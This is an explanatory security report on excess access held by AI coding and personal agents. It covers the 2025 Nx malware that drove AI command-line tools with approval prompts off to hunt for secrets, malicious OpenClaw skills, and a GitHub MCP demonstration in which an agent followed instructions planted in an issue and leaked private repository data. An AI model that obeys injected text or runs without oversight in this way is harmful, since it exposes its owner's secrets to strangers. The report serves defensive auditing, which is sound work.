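On 21 August the Nx team added a pipeline that checked the titles of proposed changes. Anyone can propose a change to public code, and if a title contained a command, the pipeline would run it. Someone pointed this out on X that evening. The team removed the pipeline from the main version of the code the next day, but it remained in some older versions, and on 24 August an attacker exploited it in one of them.

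The maintainers had thought the flaw was minor because the title checker had no access to secrets. But it could write to the repository and start other pipelines, including the publishing pipeline, which held the npm token. The attacker made the checker start an altered copy of that pipeline, which sent the token out. The title checker was a confused deputy, and a list of its own secrets would not have included the token, which it reached through the publishing pipeline.

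The first malicious versions appeared on npm at 6:32 pm US Eastern time on 26 August. A user reported them at 8:30, a team member noticed the report at 9:58, and npm removed the main packages at 10:44, after four hours and 12 minutes. Two smaller packages stayed online until 6:20 the next morning. Recent genuine versions of Nx carried a signed record of their origin, which the malicious ones lacked, but npm installs packages without one.

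The malware started through a script in the npm package that runs as soon as the package is installed. Some victims did not use Nx but had Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code, which installed the latest version of Nx just to check its version number. For them, opening the editor that evening was enough to run the malware. The maintainers also list AI agents among the programs that can install a package without the user intending it.

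### What the thieves took

The script copied environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches code for leaked secrets, also lists SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets among the script's targets. The script then used the victim's own GitHub login to post the stolen data in a new public repository in the victim's account. It encoded the data but did not encrypt it, so anyone who found the repository could read it. It also added a shutdown command to the terminal's startup files.

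The security company Wiz counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public (*s1ngularity's Aftermath*). The number of infected machines is unknown and probably higher, because the script uploaded data only where it could use GitHub's command-line tool. Wiz reported more than 2,000 verified secrets in the leak, and GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of the repositories.

GitHub soon took the repositories down, but that did not revoke the tokens in them. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, more than a day after the takedown, and almost 80% worked on the evening of the 29th. GitHub then revoked them in bulk, and by the evening of the 30th only about 5% worked. GitGuardian checked secrets of all types and found a lower share, about half, still valid. Many owners did not know they had anything to revoke. Wiz contacted more than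 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of it.

The thieves used the delay to make victims' private repositories public, starting on 28 August, with stolen GitHub tokens. Wiz counted more than 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations, while GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories. Neither company explains the difference. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in these repositories, and 11,168 of them were valid. That is about ten times the number of valid secrets it had found in the first leak, so most of the working credentials came from the repositories opened with the stolen tokens, not from the laptops.

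Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes the attack on one company. An employee opened an editor with Nx Console installed, and the malware stole the employee's GitHub token. Two days later, intruders began searching the company's pipelines for secrets and found the credentials of an account used for automation. The company's Amazon cloud trusted those pipelines, so this account gave the intruders temporary access to the cloud. The role they received could create other roles, and they used it to create one with full administrator rights. They went from a developer's token to control of the cloud in less than 72 hours. Before the company removed the intruders, they copied stored files and terminated production servers and databases.

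### How often the AI tools complied

The malware looked for the AI command-line tools Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. If it found one, it started the tool with approval prompts turned off and told it to list files that might be valuable. The attacker changed the wording of this request at least twice during the evening, and Wiz found that one version led to more refusals.

About half of the victims in Wiz's sample had at least one of the tools, compared with 33% in GitGuardian's. GitGuardian identified 366 machines where the malware tried to use one of the tools, and only 95 (26%) produced the list.

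Refusals would explain only about a third of the failures on GitGuardian's 366 machines if a quarter of the requests there were refused. In Wiz's figures, Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini refused less often. GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to refusals and suggests that these may be a valuable, if unintended, security control. Other attempts failed because the victim's account had no credit or a login did not work. Gemini's default restriction to the current workspace stopped almost a quarter of the attempts to use it. In many other cases the tool searched only the folder that contained Nx and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

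### Why approval prompts did not protect the victims

Whoever starts an agent session chooses whether it has approval prompts. Even if a developer had left every prompt on and read each command carefully, the malware could still open a second session without prompts, using the developer's files and the agent's saved login.

The same reasoning applies to most of an agent's other settings. Its permission rules and sandbox do not restrict a separate program running under the same account. That program can read the files directly or start the agent with different settings.

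Some defaults hindered the malware. Gemini's workspace restriction was one, and Claude on some machines would not run without prompts until a person confirmed that mode. These obstacles worked against an attacker who had not planned for them, but a program that can edit the agent's settings could probably remove some of them. Hive Security describes later attacks, in May and June 2026, in which malware changed coding agents' settings so that it would run again when the developer next started the agent.

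### What the AI tools added to the theft

Ordinary malware could have stolen nearly all of this without an AI tool. The script took the GitHub tokens itself, and those tokens gave access to the private repositories. The AI searches led to the upload of more than 20,000 files from 225 users. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in those files, less than 5% of the total in the leak. Most of these were keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency.

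The agent and the script ran under the same account, so starting the agent gave the malware a new way to search but did not expand its effective authority. A conventional script looks in places its author has listed, whereas a model can judge from a file's name and surroundings whether the file is likely to matter. Wiz thinks this flexibility may also help malware avoid detection but make it less reliable, because the search depends on a working tool, a valid login and a model that carries out the request.

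Searching a fixed list of locations for credentials remains effective. Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through packages, was searching 469 locations by September 2026, including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

The low yield in August 2025 is weak evidence about future attacks, though. The Nx malware used agents only to list files, and agents have become much better at long tasks since then. Malware could also use an agent to reach accounts whose credentials aren't stored on the laptop, such as a mailbox that the agent accesses through an online connector.

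### The audit entries that would have predicted the loss

Most of the losses correspond to entries that the audit of Marta's laptop would record, though nobody could have used an access map to predict that the attack would come through Nx or happen in August.

| Entry in the audit | What happened in the Nx attack |
|---|---|
| Repository token from a command-line login, with no expiry | The script copied the token and used the login to publish the stolen data |
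| Keys and passwords in environment variables | The script copied them |
| Write access to terminal startup files | The script added a shutdown command |
| Ability to send data to any website | The data left through GitHub, which many developers need for their work |
| Secrets in private repositories, one hop from the token | Thieves made the repositories public, with 11,168 valid secrets in them |
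| How to revoke each credential | Most leaked GitHub tokens worked until GitHub revoked them |

A network rule that allowed connections only to approved sites probably wouldn't have stopped the upload, because GitHub would likely have been on the list. A token limited to one repository would have helped more, because the thieves could then have exposed only that repository. Google Cloud's report recommends such tokens, with short lifetimes, and advises companies to monitor AI tools as closely as they monitor administrators' command-line tools.

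Marta's agent could also have brought in the malware. Downloading packages is one of the five pairs its task needs, so an audit that only removed excess authority would leave it in place. If the agent had installed Nx during those four hours, the script would have run under Marta's account with all 97 pairs. Isolating the agent would have confined a script that the agent installed, but not one that started from her editor. To limit what that script could reach, she would have needed fewer credentials on the laptop, or credentials that gave less access.

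### Similar attacks in 2026

The best-documented attack of 2026 also involved Nx. It began on 11 May, when a contributor installed the packages for an unrelated project. One of them was malicious and had been published 77 minutes earlier. Hsu's *Postmortem* reports that the malware stole the contributor's GitHub token and used it within 74 seconds. The project had a rule against installing packages less than seven days old, but its version of the package manager was too old to support the rule and ignored it without a warning.

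Hsu could not establish how the malware got the token. It could have read the file, obtained the token through GitHub's command-line tool or searched the tool's memory, because "any process running as the user can reach the token". The Nx team's practice was to keep this token in a password manager, but the team did not check that contributors did so, and this one had not.

On 18 May the attacker published a poisoned version of Nx Console under the contributor's identity. Maintainers removed it from Microsoft's extension marketplace after about 17 minutes and from a second marketplace after 36. Microsoft recorded 28 installs, but Nx's own data showed about 6,000 activations, and Hsu had not been able to reconcile the two figures. GitHub reported in its *Investigation update* (2026) that a poisoned extension on an employee's device had led to the theft of internal repositories, and that the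 attacker's figure of about 3,800 repositories was broadly consistent with its findings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies the extension as this version of Nx Console. Hsu's description of the malware lists where it searched for credentials and does not mention it using an AI tool.

Other attackers have copied this use of local agents. In March 2026, GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) recorded a tampered editor extension for Trivy, a security scanner, that tried to run various AI tools to gather sensitive information and publish it through GitHub. The US government's vulnerability database also lists the extension, in NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*.

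In February, someone used a stolen npm token to release an update to Cline, a coding assistant, that installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on developers' machines (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenClaw's own add-ons have also carried malware. *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an October attack in which the malware stole credentials and could spread by republishing infected packages.

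## OpenClaw: a personal agent with its owner's accounts

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer or server and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can answer email, keep a calendar, write reports from company data and run tests on code. Most owners install it deliberately, but the tampered Cline update of February 2026 put it on developers' machines without asking them. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first called it Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns. He had renamed it OpenClaw by the end of that week, so an auditor has to search for all three names.

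### What the owner installs and connects

According to a setup guide from Base, a blockchain network, the owner pastes only two commands into a terminal, one to download OpenClaw and one to configure it. The setup program prompts the owner to log in to an AI model provider and, optionally, to connect chat apps, and it installs OpenClaw as a background service. The main part of that service is the gateway, a process that holds the settings, credentials and chat connections and carries out the model's requests.

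The machine can be the owner's everyday laptop. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, also describes people using an old laptop, a Mac Mini bought for the purpose or a cheap rented server. By default, OpenClaw can run commands on the machine even before the owner connects any accounts, so Cruz understates what it can do at this stage by comparing it to an ordinary chatbot. The owner then connects the accounts that make it useful, such as Gmail and GitHub.

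OpenClaw's access therefore has two sources. By default, it has the privileges of the user account that installed it, according to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Each account the owner connects adds whatever that login permits. If Ruth, the accountant, installs OpenClaw on her work laptop and connects her mailbox, anyone who emails her can feed text to a program that can open her payslips and send messages as her.

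A coding agent usually stops when its task ends, whereas OpenClaw runs all day and receives messages from other people. IMDA warns that once an owner connects OpenClaw to a shared Slack channel, it may accept instructions from anyone there. IMDA acknowledges that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful, but wants owners to grant that access deliberately rather than by overlooking a default setting.

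### Microsoft's analysis of February 2026

Microsoft's security researchers published an analysis of OpenClaw on 19 February 2026. Their main concern was that one program downloads new code, reads text from strangers and acts with long-lasting credentials. They divide the boundary that its owner has to defend into three parts:

- Identity is the set of tokens the agent uses for services such as mail, code repositories and cloud accounts.
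- Execution covers the tools with which it can change something, including files, commands and messages.
- Persistence covers the ways a change can last from one run to the next, such as settings, saved tasks and schedules.

Persistence is easy to overlook on an access map. On Marta's map, most of it falls under one pair, writing to the rest of her home folder.

The researchers describe a plausible attack in five steps. An attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace for add-ons. A developer installs it because it looks useful, or, if the agent's settings allow it, the agent installs it without asking. The skill then gains access to the agent's stored tokens and to the files that hold its standing instructions. With those tokens, the attacker works through the services' normal interfaces, and the activity looks like the automation the owner set up. Finally,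 the attacker changes the configuration to keep this access, for example by adding a scheduled task or approving a new app on one of the owner's accounts.

Deleting the skill does not undo that last step. An owner who finds a malicious skill also has to check schedules, saved instructions and app approvals, and revoke the tokens.

An attacker can also send an agent instructions without using a skill. Some owners let their agents read Moltbook, a social network where agents post messages to one another, and instructions hidden in one post can reach many agents at once.

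The researchers conclude that owners should treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keep it off ordinary personal and company workstations. They add that for most organisations the right decision may be not to use it at all. Microsoft sells the security products it recommends alongside this advice, but the central argument follows from what the program can access by default.

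### Microsoft's minimum conditions, counted on Marta's map

Microsoft sets minimum conditions for organisations that want to try OpenClaw anyway: a separate machine, dedicated credentials, non-sensitive data, monitoring and regular rebuilding. The separate machine can be a second computer or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

Suppose Marta gives OpenClaw the same job she gave her coding agent, fixing one failing test. She writes to it through its own control page, so there is no chat account to count. Running on her laptop with her logins, it has the same 97 operation–resource pairs as the coding agent.

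| Access | Her laptop, her logins | Separate machine, her logins | Separate machine, dedicated login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rest of home folder | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Repositories | 80 | 80 | 2 |
| Servers | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cloud accounts | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mailbox | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Package registry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Production database | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **97** | **97** | **7** |

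The middle column shows what happens if Marta buys a second computer and signs in to everything again. The agent can no longer reach her personal files, which is a gain, but the total stays the same because the new machine has its own home folder. Dedicated credentials reduce the total to 7. The agent gets one account that can read and write the shop's repository, and the service records its work under that account's name instead of "marta". Five of the seven pairs are necessary, so the excess falls from 92 to 2.

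**Non-sensitive data** leaves the total at 7 but reduces the harm each pair could do. This condition also rules out some work. If the shop's code is confidential or contains a working password, Marta has to prepare a cleaned copy before the agent can start.

**Monitoring** and **rebuilding** limit how long an attacker can benefit from the two excess pairs, but they don't remove any pairs. The two excess pairs are reading and writing the new machine's home folder, where OpenClaw keeps its settings and memory. Microsoft advises owners to check that folder for unexpected rules and newly trusted sources, reinstall regularly, and rebuild immediately if the agent behaves oddly. Backups make rebuilding quicker, but one made after an attack can restore the attacker's instructions. A copy of OpenClaw's whole settings folder also contains its credentials, so Microsoft suggests backing up only the workspace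 inside it.

### Finding OpenClaw across a company

A company can apply these conditions only to agents it knows about. Microsoft's researchers supply searches for Microsoft Defender, security software that collects records from employees' computers. The searches cover the previous 30 days.

| Search | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Process records containing any of OpenClaw's three names | The computer, the command and an account name | Computers that don't report to Defender; renamed copies; possibly an agent that has run for over 30 days without restarting |
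| Commands that install a skill from ClawHub | Each skill's name and how many computers installed it, rarest first | Skills that somebody copied in by hand |
| Online apps with high-privilege consents | The app, its publisher, its permissions and how many users approved it | Plain keys, browser sessions and employees' private accounts |
| Ports on which an OpenClaw process accepts connections | The local address, the port and an account name | Other programs that pass internet traffic on to a local port |

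The process search prints the account of whatever started the agent, which is normally the agent's own account. If a system service started it, the record can show the system's account even though the agent runs as Marta, so an auditor should confirm the account on the machine itself.

The consent search has the opposite problem to the process search. It lists every powerful app in the company's accounts without showing which ones belong to agents, so someone has to check with the users who approved them. Microsoft also provides a search for agents that start command shells or download tools, which is more useful for spotting an attack in progress than for building an inventory.

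Microsoft (2026) announced on 1 May that its Defender and Intune products would find local agents on Windows computers, starting with OpenClaw, and that companies could block the common ways of running it. Microsoft's inventory of these agents is still in preview, but it has since grown to include Claude Code, Codex and many others. It counts each combination of user, device and type of agent once. If one person used Claude Code in 15 project folders on one computer, the inventory would list a single agent, so an auditor who needs to know how each session starts has to get that information elsewhere.

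For each agent, the inventory shows the user, the process, any tool servers it detects and whether the agent approves its own actions. It covers only Windows computers enrolled in Defender, and Microsoft says it neither raises alerts nor assesses an agent's security settings. One of the supplied queries follows two links from the computer to sensitive resources. On Marta's map, it would go from her laptop to her account and then to the production cloud account, stopping one link before the customer database. The query also follows every user with credentials on the computer, including people who have never used the agent.

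### Agents open to the internet

Researchers have also counted OpenClaw installations by scanning the internet for control pages that respond. OpenClaw accepts connections only from its own machine unless the owner changes that setting. Cruz, of the security company Bitsight, found that many owners had changed it because they ran OpenClaw on a rented server and wanted to reach it from anywhere. Some put another web server in front of OpenClaw to forward traffic to it. OpenClaw then treated every visitor as local, which could let anyone in without a password.

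Censys, which scans the internet continuously, found 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Bitsight counted more than 30,000 distinct instances between 27 January and 8 February. In February, the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

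Most of the exposed instances that Censys found still required a token for access, although Cruz discovered that OpenClaw would accept the single letter "a" as one. Infosecurity Magazine reports that SecurityScorecard found exploitable flaws in 63% of deployments, but SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives the figure as 35.4%. The company was updating its data every 15 minutes, which may explain part of the difference.

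CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard's count later reached 135,000 in February and that a Censys search on 31 March returned 63,070, which it calculates as a fall of about 53%. The figures come from different scanners, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but a fall is plausible after weeks of public warnings. Closing the port removes an owner's agent from these counts but doesn't change what the agent can do. A company that scans only its own registered addresses will miss an employee's OpenClaw on a private cloud account, even if that agent holds work credentials.

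### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Counts of malicious skills vary even more, because researchers examined different sets of skills and used different definitions. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that the security company Koi had audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. Of these, 335 included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that actually stole data from Macs. Koi's total had risen to 824 by 16 February.

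By 5 February, Antiy CERT, another security team, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. Li et al. point out that publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) gives a much stricter count of 76 malicious skills, all confirmed by hand in an older copy of ClawHub. The researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged, so 76 is a minimum.

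ClawHub began screening skills after the February reports. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) covers the results for 67,453 skills on 31 May. The marketplace's automated review rated 206 as malicious and 25,504, or 38%, as suspicious. The researchers caution that these verdicts don't measure how common malicious skills are. Three scanners examined the skills, and 82% of the skills flagged by any scanner were flagged by only one. Several of the researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation or for NVIDIA, which supplies one of the scanners.

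The scanners' results differ partly because they check for different things. Antivirus engines detect known malware, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks for risky instructions and broad permissions. One skill copies meeting notes to the owner's computer using a login session already on the machine. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the marketplace rated it clean because the skill discloses what it does. Both results are reasonable, and an access audit should record the skill's use of that session whatever the scanners report.

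Screening has not stopped every attack. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills still available between February and May 2026. One had evaded scanners because its file was unusually large, and it was still available in mid-May although other researchers had exposed it in March. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Warnings can also be too common to help. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (November 2026) found that SkillSpector flagged up to 45.8% of the skills analysed with a warning not to install them. Users who see that warning on almost half of skills will probably learn to ignore it.

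### Singapore's case study

IMDA's case study, published on 14 May 2026, recommends much the same basic conditions as Microsoft, including treating a rebuild as "an expected control". IMDA drew on Microsoft's experience, as well as that of Singapore's government technology and cybersecurity agencies and several companies, so its agreement with Microsoft is not independent confirmation.

Microsoft and IMDA differ most in their conclusions. Microsoft suggests that most organisations may be better off without OpenClaw. IMDA says the aim is to use such agents within clear limits rather than avoid them, but it advises against the open-source version for critical systems, financial transactions and sensitive personal data. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, with over 100 rated high and more than 10 critical, which supports IMDA's caution.

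IMDA also gives more detail on how to limit an agent:

- **Several narrow agents.** One agent might handle the calendar and another a coding project, so that an attacker who takes over one doesn't gain the access of both.
- **Credentials outside the agent.** The agent sends requests with a placeholder, and a separate service replaces it with the real token. On an access map, the pairs remain, because the agent can still cause the actions. But a thief who copies the agent's files gets only placeholders.
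- **Approval enforced by systems.** A payment or deletion should wait for a person because a separate system blocks it. An instruction telling the model to ask first may fail.
- **Controls the agent can't change.** The off switch, network rules and logs should be out of its reach. IMDA also advises moving OpenClaw's logs from a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart.

IMDA warns that basic containers or virtual machines may not isolate an agent well enough, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. That reason doesn't apply to virtual machines, so it doesn't count against Microsoft's advice to use one. A virtual machine can still have too much network access or hold its owner's passwords, so IMDA also recommends testing the restrictions.

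### OpenClaw's defaults in late 2026

OpenClaw changes quickly, so a version number in an audit record can be out of date within days. The project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days by the time version 2.0 came out on 30 August (Rudolph, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, 2026).

On the *Security* page, OpenClaw's developers describe its defaults as "conservative", which is a fair description of the defaults for who can contact the agent. On an ordinary computer, the gateway accepts only local connections. Most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing on the message, and groups need the owner's permission. The developers document some exceptions, including ready-made container images, which accept outside connections by default.

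The defaults are much less conservative about what the agent can do. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states that "sandboxing is off by default" and that commands run on the gateway's machine without prompts. If Marta installed OpenClaw on her laptop today and kept these settings, her map would still have 97 pairs. In OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the developers call the lack of prompts "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate choice about the user experience. They also don't count a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox.

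OpenClaw's developers assume that each gateway has one owner, or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority over its tools. By default, an agent outside the sandbox can read other agents' conversations on the same gateway, including conversations with other users. The developers advise people who don't trust one another to use separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

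The developers recommend that owners decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and assume throughout that someone can manipulate the model. The standard container sandbox, if turned on, has no network connection or administrator rights. `openclaw sandbox explain` shows where commands will run, and `openclaw security audit` reports risky settings. Both check only OpenClaw's configuration, so they don't show what a connected login permits at the mail provider or the repository service.

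## The GitHub connector: one access token for every repository

The login an agent uses for an online service determines how much it can do there. This matters on GitHub because one account often holds both public code and private company files. GitHub's own connector for agents is the GitHub MCP Server, a tool server that follows the Model Context Protocol. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

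### How the connector acts on GitHub

The connector gives the agent a list of tools, such as one that reads an issue and another that opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code that anyone can see if the repository is public. When the model calls a tool, the connector converts the request to GitHub's format, attaches a token and sends it. GitHub looks up the account and permissions behind the token, then carries out the request or refuses it. The connector passes the result back to the model, which never needs to see the token.

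A user can run the connector locally or use the remote version that GitHub hosts. With the remote version, the agent program can first send a request without a token, and the refusal can include the scope the program needs. The program then opens a login page in the user's browser and receives a token once the user approves.

The local version usually reads a personal access token from an environment variable. The user creates this token on GitHub's website. The protocol's rules on requesting narrow scopes don't cover this arrangement. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and tells local servers to take their credentials from the environment instead.

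GitHub offers two kinds of personal access token. The user chooses scopes for a classic token, and each scope applies to every repository the user can access. A fine-grained token also lets the user choose the repositories. Both kinds belong to the user's account, so GitHub treats the agent's requests as the user's own. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, this is why the agent can reach private data.

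### Two tools needed, about 40 available

Parkinson and colleagues work through an example using the connector's release of 25 August 2026. A user connects a coding assistant with a classic token that has the broad `repo` scope. This gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools in that repository.

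The hypothetical user works with 50 repositories. Forty tools and 50 repositories make up to 2,000 combinations, and the task needs two of them. The actual number is somewhat lower because some tools don't act on a repository, but it is still far more than the task needs.

Even a careful user can end up with this token, because GitHub's setup instructions for the connector list `repo` under "Minimum scopes". On the same page, however, GitHub advises using different tokens for different projects. GitHub also turns on the tools for repositories, issues and pull requests by default.

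### The 2025 demonstration

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed what a stranger could do with this excess access. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with a public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can post an issue in a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing instructions for an agent.

The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the public repository's issues. The agent read the planted issue and followed its instructions, putting information from the private repositories in a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private projects, a plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

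Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The report shows that the attack was possible but gives no success rate, and a newer model might refuse. The connector's code worked as intended, so Invariant Labs argues that GitHub alone could not fix the problem by changing its server.

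The agent was a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. The stranger was allowed to post an issue but not to read the private repositories. The agent could read them because it had the owner's token, and it used that access for the stranger. GitHub checked every request and found a valid token from an account with the right permissions.

Surapani and colleagues propose that an authorization check consider together whose authority the agent holds and whether the text that prompted the action is entitled to use that authority. GitHub can determine whose authority the agent holds from the token, but it can't check whether the text was entitled to use it, because the request doesn't record that a stranger's issue prompted the action.

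### Harmless permissions that are dangerous together

The attack used three permissions: reading issues in a public repository, opening a pull request there, and reading the owner's private repositories. Anyone can do the first two, and the owner might well want an agent to do the third for other tasks. An auditor who examined these permissions one at a time could reasonably approve all of them.

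*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its usual name. An agent has the lethal trifecta if it can access private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then tell the agent to fetch the data and send it out. The GitHub connector provides all three in a single tool server, but they can just as easily come from separate tools that a user has combined. Outward communication is especially hard to prevent because an agent can leak data by loading an image from an attacker's website or by giving the user a link to click.

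Some companies sell filters that look for injected instructions. Willison doubts these are enough, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways and a filter that catches 95% of attacks still lets some through. Invariant Labs, which sells such protection, found that many off-the-shelf detectors missed its attack.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

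- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes that send nothing out. An agent that reads a stranger's message and then deletes a company database breaks Meta's rule even if no data leaves the company.

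For the GitHub connector, removing any one property would have stopped the leak, at some cost to the user:

| Property removed | Change to the set-up | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Show the agent only text from people who can already change the code | Bug reports from outsiders |
| Private data | Give the agent a token that can't open private repositories | Work on private code in the same session |
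| Changes and outward communication | Give the agent read-only access and no other way to send data, or have a person approve each write | Fixes made while nobody is watching |

The rule applies to a whole session because text stays in the model's context even after the agent loses permission to read the source. Suppose an agent reads a private file, gives up that access, and then gains permission to post publicly. It never has both permissions at once, but it can still post what it read. Parkinson and colleagues therefore suggest that a session keep these properties until the system discards the agent's context. Meta does allow an agent to browse the internet first and open private data later, provided that it permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens the data.

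Human approval, the fallback in Meta's rule, depends on how carefully people review each request. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably legitimate, so the figure doesn't prove that people were careless, but someone who approves nearly every request may well miss one they should refuse. Meta acknowledges this weakness and describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule also does little to prevent honest mistakes, which can happen without untrustworthy input.

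### What a narrower token would have prevented

A fine-grained token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented the leak, as Parkinson and colleagues note. It would have blocked the attack at two steps, since the agent could not have opened the private repositories or created the pull request. The planted issue could still have made the agent write a misleading summary, but the owner's salary would have stayed private.

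The owner's next request may need different access. To fix a failing build, for example, the agent has to write code. If it has write access to only that repository, it still can't leak the private ones, but an injected instruction could make it damage the public code. The task after that may involve a different repository. Some legitimate tasks need the whole trifecta, such as moving code from a private repository to a public one while dealing with comments from outsiders.

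A user who has to create a new token for each task will be tempted to make one broad token and keep it. Researchers are testing systems that narrow permissions automatically. Invariant Labs proposes a simpler rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, enforced by a program that inspects each tool call. This rule would have stopped the demonstration without a new token. It would also block any legitimate task that involves two repositories, and it covers only calls that pass through that program.

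On Marta's laptop, the agent reaches 40 repositories through a token that a command-line tool saved. Suppose she revokes it and creates a fine-grained token that can read and write only the shop's repository. The repository pairs fall from 80 to 2, and the total becomes

$$2 + 2 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 19.$$

Fixing the failing test still needs five pairs, so the excess falls from 92 to 14. With a read-only token the total would be 18, but the agent couldn't deliver the fix.

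Marta has to revoke the old token. If she installs the GitHub connector with the narrow token but leaves the command-line login in place, the agent can run the command-line tool and the total is still 97. She presumably needs the other 39 repositories for her own work, so she has to keep a login for them somewhere the agent can't reach.

The fall from 97 to 19 also obscures that the agent still has the lethal trifecta. Her mailbox is enough to provide it, because strangers can write to her, her messages are private, and the agent can send mail. An auditor can catch this by marking which rows of the access map bring in strangers' text, which expose private data, and which let the agent change or send something. If all three marks appear anywhere on the map, the agent has the trifecta, however few pairs remain.

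### How rarely people narrow a default

Excess access on GitHub long predates agents. A GitHub workflow is a pipeline that runs when something happens in a repository, such as a change to the code or a new comment. Each run gets a temporary token for that repository. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories and classed 99.8% as over-privileged because they could write to the repository as well as read it.

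That figure is not based on an assessment of what each workflow needed. At the time, GitHub gave workflows write access unless a developer restricted it in the workflow file. Only 900 of the files, or 0.2%, contained the setting for doing so, and the other 99.8% kept the default. Of the 900, 62% set access to read-only.

Some of the workflows must have needed write access. The researchers found repositories by looking for activity that workflows had left there between 2019 and July 2021, so their sample over-represents workflows that change things. The setting was also new, since GitHub introduced it in April 2021 (GitHub, 2021). The study is therefore strong evidence that people seldom change a broad default, but weaker evidence about how many workflows had access they didn't need.

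Even so, the default was risky. Koishybayev and colleagues found that a workflow could write to the repository even if a comment on an issue had started it. A stranger could therefore start a program that had more authority than they did, much as the planted issue set off the agent. They also found that two outside services that build and test code, Travis CI and CircleCI, asked for read-only access to code on GitHub's competitors Bitbucket and GitLab. On GitHub, the only scope such services could request was `repo`, which covered all of the user's public and private repositories.

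GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for new organisations and new personal repositories, but left existing ones unchanged. New repositories in an organisation inherit its setting, so one created today in an old organisation may still start with write access. When GitHub later released a tool that watches workflows and recommends the minimum permissions, it said a significant number of workflows still had full write access they didn't need.

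The permissions are also still coarse. A workflow consists of jobs, and each job runs a series of steps, often using code written by other people. GitHub sets permissions for the whole job, so if one step has to write to the repository, the others in that job can too. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) argues that this still violates least privilege.

### Changes to the connector

GitHub has added several protections to the connector since the demonstration. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and other secrets. Scanning would help if an agent followed an injected instruction to publish a token, but it probably wouldn't have caught the demonstration's leak, because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

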